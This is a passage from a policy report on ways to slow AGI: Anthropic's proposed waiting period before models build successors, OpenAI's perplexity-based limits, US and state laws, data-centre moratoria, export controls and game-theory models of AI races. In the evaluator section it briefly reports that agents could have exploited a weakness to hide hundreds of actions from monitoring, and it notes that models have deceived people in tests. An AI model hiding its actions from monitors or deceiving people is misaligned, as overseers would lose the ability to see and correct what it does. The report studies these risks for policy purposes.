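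w × (1 − 1/s)

days. Suppose that s is 1.5, an invented figure. Anthropic's 14 days would then cost it less than five days per generation, and the proposed 60 to 90 days would cost 20 to 30.

The rule has much more effect if self-improvement starts to accelerate rapidly. Without a wait, an AI might build its successor in a week, and that successor might build the next one in three days. With a 14-day wait, each model must be two weeks old before it can contribute to the next, so a chain in which each model helps build its successor could have at most 26 links in a year. A 60-day wait lowers the limit to six links, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits the longer waits better, because a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement in a year.

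The rule would be hard to enforce. An engineer who uses the new model to make training more reliable might be doing safety work, capability work or both, and companies would have a reason to call it safety work. They could also raise capability in steps too small to count as "significantly more powerful". According to NDTV Profit, Amodei said in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to get around than assessments of how models behave. Embedded evaluators could catch some evasion if they could see which model each research team was using.

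### OpenAI's limits relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

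Under OpenAI's other principle, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

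A limit on how far AI may exceed people would not by itself delay AGI, which only has to match them. Whether OpenAI's proposal would delay AGI depends on where the first threshold lies, which OpenAI didn't say. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI also didn't say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to those that didn't.

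### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. This score, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, has the formula

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p)

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models use tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm.

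Suppose the next three words of a text are "sat down quietly", and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which average −1.386. The perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

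Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores on 22 November. He is the company's chief scientist, and he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on computer code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI's models could do at each level, and the conversion to ordinary perplexity is simple:

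| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown; OpenAI expects new abilities |

On this scale, the first ChatGPT and a model that makes new mathematical discoveries are about half a "choice" apart. Tiny differences in score can matter a great deal, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear where. He wants companies to agree on a level they won't pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes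 that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

He is open about the measure's faults. Mint's *Explained* quotes four of them:

- Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
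- Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, smaller improvements in the score would mean larger leaps in intelligence.

The third fault could make a limit based on perplexity alone ineffective. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score although they came out nearly three years apart. If the industry had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. A company that reached the limit today could use its compute for reinforcement learning instead. The unknown floor creates a different problem, because evenly spaced limits would permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

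A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on compute, as a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued in a personal capacity. Better pretraining methods lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would not loosen whenever researchers found a better method.

### Objections and replies

#### Self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit the company. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company gets rules written to hold back its competitors. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting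 in Congress, and one of its lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

The economist Alex Tabarrok answers, in UA.News' account, that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and largely distrust the industry. The details of Amodei's plan also count somewhat in his favour, since a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask to remain liable for damages or invite states to impose stricter rules. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice when rivals are only months behind, although investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

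A rule can be good even if self-interest motivates it. Fixed safety costs burden small companies more than large ones under almost any regulation, so a better test of a proposed rule is whether it would also stop Anthropic. A waiting period would, because the company with the strongest model has the most to lose by not using it.

#### No enforcer

Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". That is a good argument for shared rules, but OpenAI's own proposal makes nobody responsible for enforcing them. Amodei accepts that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence outright, replied to him that "Blog posts are nice. Laws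 are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

A law could also be weak. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it as the one it really follows. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training is the strongest answer, provided they have the expertise and courage to do it.

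#### Evaluators without full access

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the AI company does, he argues, they will depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check its books. He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

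Mowshowitz likes the commitment but says it has not fully held up in practice. Companies have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The evaluators' record so far is better than Karpf's comparison suggests. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and published several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. METR also published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, shortly after the company had called for a slowdown. Arthur Andersen published no such findings about Enron. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported. Evaluators in this position can warn the public but cannot stop a training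 run.

#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed not to train stronger models before 2028, a court might well treat them as a cartel, even if their motive was safety. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He suggests that officials could host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

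OpenAI's plan for shared limits faces the same antitrust problem. Altman links the plan to the White House Accord, in which six companies agreed to establish safety standards, but the accord has no legal force and can't exempt them from antitrust law. Each company can still act separately, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, and publish what it is doing in the hope that others will follow. A binding limit would require Congress either to allow the companies to agree on one or to set one in law.

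## National laws and limits on data centres and chips

Unlike a company's own pause, a national law can bind every competitor in a country at once. But the main laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish and report information. Governments have gone further in restricting data centres and chips, usually to keep electricity bills down or hold back China rather than to delay AGI.

### The points at which a law can act

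Requiring developers to get permission before training delays development directly, because the training run can't start until a regulator agrees. Requiring permission only before release, like a company's own decision to hold back a product, makes customers wait but mostly doesn't affect research. Limits on chips, electricity or land slow development only if companies can neither get them elsewhere nor manage with less.

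Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test for longer, before training as well as before release, even though the law forbids neither. Liability works badly for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster cost $10 trillion and the company responsible were worth $1 trillion, it could pay at most a tenth of the damages. The White House wants to limit liability further. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a plan for Congress under which states could not penalise developers when somebody else uses their products to break the law.

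### The laws on frontier models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may train models above this threshold, but they must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order it off the European market, so the Act could delay a release. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a company can launch in other countries first.

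California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Laws rarely cover internal use, but this one only gives the state information and doesn't let it stop the work. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of sales Reuters reported for July.

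New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works similarly, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that provision.

None of these three laws caps model capability or compute. A developer that files its reports and follows its own published framework may train a model of any size at any speed.

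### The White House Accord

At the federal level, Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. Newsday reported that an order he signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

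On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor separately check that the controls work, and a board committee receives their findings.

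The accord could make accidents like the one at Hugging Face less likely, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop, however bad the findings are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They will therefore find it harder to oppose a law that only makes the same audits compulsory.

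Trump also ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will now have to state that it doesn't cover all AI.

### Bills to pause AI or ban superintelligence

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

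The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the new department would adjust every year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that much compute, so the pause would cover the whole frontier. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Casar promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

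Once the pause ended, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and approval for each model before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit their plans before development began. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology to be destroyed.

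The bill would certainly slow AGI, but nobody can say by how much. Setting up a department and writing major rules would probably take more than a year. A president who wanted AI to advance would fill the department's posts quickly, but one who wanted a halt could leave them empty, creating the kind of indefinite pause that Belrose warned about. Unless the department made an exception, the ban on modifying models would also block some of the alignment research that the pause is supposed to make time for, because researchers often have to retrain a capable model to test a way of making it safer.

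Whether the permanent ban covers AGI depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, which would have made AGI illegal. News reports of the bill introduced three weeks later describe AI that exceeds or surpasses human abilities, so a system that only equals them might be allowed. In practice, the bill may still rule out most such systems, because it also bans "precursor" systems that can deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, and models have already deceived people in tests. Casar says it also bans "AI building AI".

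Current employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in November (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

Other bills are milder or work through buildings instead of models:

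| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Stop new and expanded AI data centres until Congress passes national rules | Delay through a shortage of compute |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make developers submit models above 10²⁶ FLOP to federal testing before release | Delays release only |
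| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Require independent audits and let the government step in over catastrophic risks | None unless the government steps in |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Lieu, Moran | Make developers able to shut down their most powerful models | None by itself |

The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) is the official text of the first of these, and Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) lists no cosponsors for it. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects because it began with sponsors from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding audits of recursive self-improvement and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican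 co-author.

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override Trump's veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. That might be possible for audits but is hard to imagine for a pause, which most Democrats haven't endorsed either.

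In Britain, a similar bill proposed by the MP Alex Sobel would make developing superintelligent AI a crime, restrict its precursors and require the government to seek a global ban, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Federal pre-emption of state law

With Congress deadlocked, states have written most of the American rules, and the industry wants federal law to override them, which is called pre-emption. None of the current state laws would delay AGI, so the dispute matters here mainly because it decides whether a state could pass a stronger one. A strong law in California would have a large effect because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

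Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states and cut some broadband funding to those with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alan Butler, who objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Courts haven't settled the question, but legal pressure can sway states without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

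In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but still let them regulate how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that, in return, large developers would have faced audits by licensed auditors every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A ban that began in 2027 would have lasted until 2030. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AGI could easily arrive before then.

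Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state compute cap doesn't obviously fall under any of these, though a company would surely argue in court that it did. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force.

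The industry's main complaint is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that the costs fall most heavily on small firms (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This is a fair point about rules for chatbots and online age checks. It has little force against rules for frontier models, because few small firms can afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which the FRONTIER Act applies (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

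The White House's plan would also leave local authorities free to decide where data centres go, so even if it passed in full, it would not override the restrictions that voters have pushed hardest for.

### Restrictions on building data centres

On 14 July, New York became the first state to pause large new data centres. Governor Hochul's order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for centres that use 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. The pause will end once the state has finished its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was only just being sent to Hochul on 2 December.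 Maine's legislature also approved a statewide freeze, but its governor vetoed it in April.

Cities and counties have enacted most of the restrictions on data centres. Fourteen state legislatures had also received bills to restrict them by July, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The November votes added more restrictions, though perhaps fewer than early reports of a near-total defeat for the industry implied. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes) cites a count of about 45 ballot measures, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed.

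These local bans are vulnerable to legal challenge. Developers have sued, and several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria as a result, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told the county it had no power to impose one.

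New York's pause also looks much smaller beside the states where companies are building. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures from the research firm Cleanview:

| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17,378 MW | 36,406 MW |
| Texas | 7,036 MW | 98,633 MW |
| New York | 205 MW | 9,797 MW |

New York has less than 1% of the operating capacity in these three states and about 7% of the planned capacity. Companies can also train a model far from its users, so a training centre can move to another state more easily than most businesses can. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment elsewhere.

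The threshold also leaves a gap, because New York's order would allow a new 49-megawatt centre. If each chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a centre of that size could run over 32,000 of them. Chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks at full speed.

A pause in Texas would matter more than one in New York, because Texas has ten times the planned capacity. Governor Abbott paused approvals there in August. If the moratorium his successor wants stopped building for several years, companies would struggle to find that much power and land elsewhere quickly. But many of the planned centres would never have opened anyway, since developers often announce more than they build. A pause on new approvals also hardly affects the next year or so of AI progress, which will depend on data centres that already exist or are under construction.

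A national moratorium like the one Sanders proposed would prevent companies from moving projects to another state. The planned projects in these three states would multiply the states' capacity almost sevenfold, so a freeze could eventually prevent most of the industry's growth in American compute. Companies could still build abroad, fill existing buildings with better chips and improve their algorithms.

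### Export controls on chips

The United States also limits which chips its companies may sell to China, in order to keep China behind, but the policy has been erratic. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

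If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, all 880,000 together could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 hours. Real training runs are less efficient, and the chips would have gone to many different companies, but Chinese developers have still lost a great deal of compute by not receiving them.

Chinese developers have other ways of getting some restricted computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against them renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, which had been a loophole. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. Members of both parties now want to use the annual defence bill to tighten the controls. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced American chips or use them remotely.

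Export controls slow Chinese companies, but they probably don't delay the first AGI if an American company is in the lead. As long as demand exceeds supply, the chips Nvidia can't sell to China go to other buyers, quite possibly American AI companies. The controls may even bring AGI forward slightly by moving compute to the companies closest to building it. They could contribute to a delay indirectly, if a longer American lead made the US government more willing to slow down.

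### Do rules slow invention or only adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that laws and institutions mainly slow society's adoption of AI. They distinguish inventing better methods from making useful products, and both from the much slower process of changing how people and organisations work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them, which took decades. A hospital that buys an AI system likewise has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if the methods improve quickly. They would rather make society resilient to AI's harms than restrict who can build it.

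This argument applies to most AI rules, since they govern release and use. Such rules could hold back AI's effect on jobs for many years while barely changing when a laboratory first builds AGI. They could still change a forecast, depending on how it defines AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, so a ban on release would postpone AGI under that definition even if a company had been using such a system internally for years.

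Forecasters who expect fast progress reply that AI companies don't face the obstacles hospitals do in using new models. Their engineers can start using a model the day it is ready, without a regulator's approval. If the model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner, even if neither is released to the public. A company that holds back a product could even have more chips for research, because it wouldn't need them to serve customers.

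Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can speed up indefinitely in this way, because experiments take time and some lessons come only from using a system in the real world. If they are right, delaying a release could also slow invention, because developers would lose those lessons and revenue. But METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, though uncertain, supports the reply. Laboratories already seem to be adopting AI quickly in their own work. The rules most likely to slow that work are those that apply to internal use, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes, or limit the compute for experiments.

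## Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

A country can restrict AI research in its own laboratories but not in other countries'. Trump gives this as his reason for rejecting a slowdown, and companies make the same argument about each other. According to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the argument holds under some beliefs about the danger of AI and fails under others. Even two countries that would both prefer to stop may keep racing because neither trusts the other.

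### The same choice as two different games

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first. But if a country races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI and ruining both countries, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A country that pauses and still wins always does so safely. A safe win is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth 0 in the harshest version, and a disaster is worth −C to each country.

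Suppose the two are equally capable. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formula gives it an 82% chance, assuming little uncertainty about the technology. With C = 1, a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, and the average payoffs are as follows (country A's first, then country B's):

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
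| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and only 0.06 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking a promise to pause even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

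Now suppose that both countries consider a disaster three times as bad:

| C = 3 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

If B pauses, A's payoff from racing is now only 0.33, so A would rather pause too. But if B races, A still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too.

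The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when C reaches about 1.6. A country should pause while its rival races only if C exceeds about 8.9. This threshold is so high because the rival wins 82% of the time when a country pauses alone, so the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 12%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding that players race however large the shared disaster would be, because the prospect of coming second removes most of the value of waiting.

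In an assurance game, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. Pausing is the better choice if that likelihood is at least 79% with C = 2, 48% with C = 3, or 20% with C = 5. A very worried government can therefore accept a deal with weak inspections, while a mildly worried one needs much stronger assurance that its rival will pause.

If each country expects a share of the benefits even when it loses, so that losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the race becomes an assurance game at C = 0.8, and the countries in the first table could already stop if they trusted each other. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because a country then gains less by rushing.

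One government that isn't worried about the dangers of AGI is enough to keep the race going, because it will race whatever its rival does. The rival knows this and races as well, although it is more worried and would have preferred a joint pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence of what researchers and voters think, but not of what a president believes. The model also makes a pause look more attractive than it is, because in it a pause always leads to safe superintelligence and delaying the benefits does no harm.

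In reality, companies can also revise their decisions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end.

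If the risk of disaster is low, rival companies race. If it is high, the only outcome that can last is pacing, where both develop no faster than safety research advances. In between, either outcome can last, and each company does what it expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development. Pacing would then halve that growth, but both companies would still earn more on average by pacing if racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster above 5%. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, though in this model it never rules out a race completely.

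Selfish companies could in principle slow down together without a law, but only if the risk were large enough to affect their own profit forecasts and they quickly noticed when one of them sped up.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can erode safety even when nobody wants a disaster. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

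Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, and teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, the teams are about equally skilled, and skimping on safety can decide the race.

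Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

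s × e / μ = 1/2

This gives s = μ/(2e), or 0.5. Each team accepts a 50% risk of disaster to keep up with the other, and neither wins more often than if both had been perfectly careful. With n teams, s is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When two teams compete and each knows its own capability x but not its rival's, each chooses a safety level s = x/(1 + e), where e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. With full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.1 accepts a 90% risk of disaster, while one that leads by 1 can be completely safe.

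Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk falls as capability becomes more important and as enmity declines. It is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Once teams know their own, learning the other's usually raises the risk, because two strong teams that discover they are evenly matched will both take risks. The exception is when enmity and μ are both low, as in the fourth row. There, teams that know only their own capability often take risks because they know they are weak, and some would take fewer if they learned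 that they had a comfortable lead.

Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows the capabilities of all. More competitors can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

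Enmity is closely related to C in the earlier tables, because both depend on how much worse disaster is than defeat, compared with how much worse defeat is than victory. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to C = 1, and an enmity of 0.25 to C = 3. Diplomats who make defeat less frightening therefore change the incentives in the same way as scientists who make disaster more frightening.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a company can build up its AI in secret until release, it can gain a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. This seems to contradict Armstrong's result on information, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and never respond to each other. News that the race is close gives rivals a reason to cut corners if they have no agreement, but rivals with an agreement need to see each other's progress to keep it.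 OpenAI's published perplexity scores would help companies check a common limit, but until there is one, the scores mainly show competitors how close the race is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who don't trust each other might still hold back out of fear of attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Countries can already sabotage each other's AI projects, for example by cyberattack. If a country expects its rivals to disable any project that threatens to give it dominance, it has much less reason to start one.

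The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, and that they don't advocate attacks. They want to make that situation stable enough to discourage dangerous projects without causing a war.

The first payoff table shows roughly how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose a successful attack leaves the racing country as badly off as one that paused while its rival raced. A country would then gain nothing by racing against a pausing rival if it expected the attack to work more than about 14% of the time. Even an unreliable threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without a treaty.

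The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. A government can threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the dangerous system exists. It would have to judge from outside which of its rival's training runs had gone too far, and the most important advance might be a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. The rival may not know how far it can go before provoking sabotage.

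Sabotage would probably also delay a project rather than end it. An attacker who ruins a training run may set its rival back by weeks or months, but the rival then repairs the damage and protects its data centres better. As the defences improve, the attacker has to strike earlier or use more force. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American territory, and nobody could be confident that the fighting would stop there.

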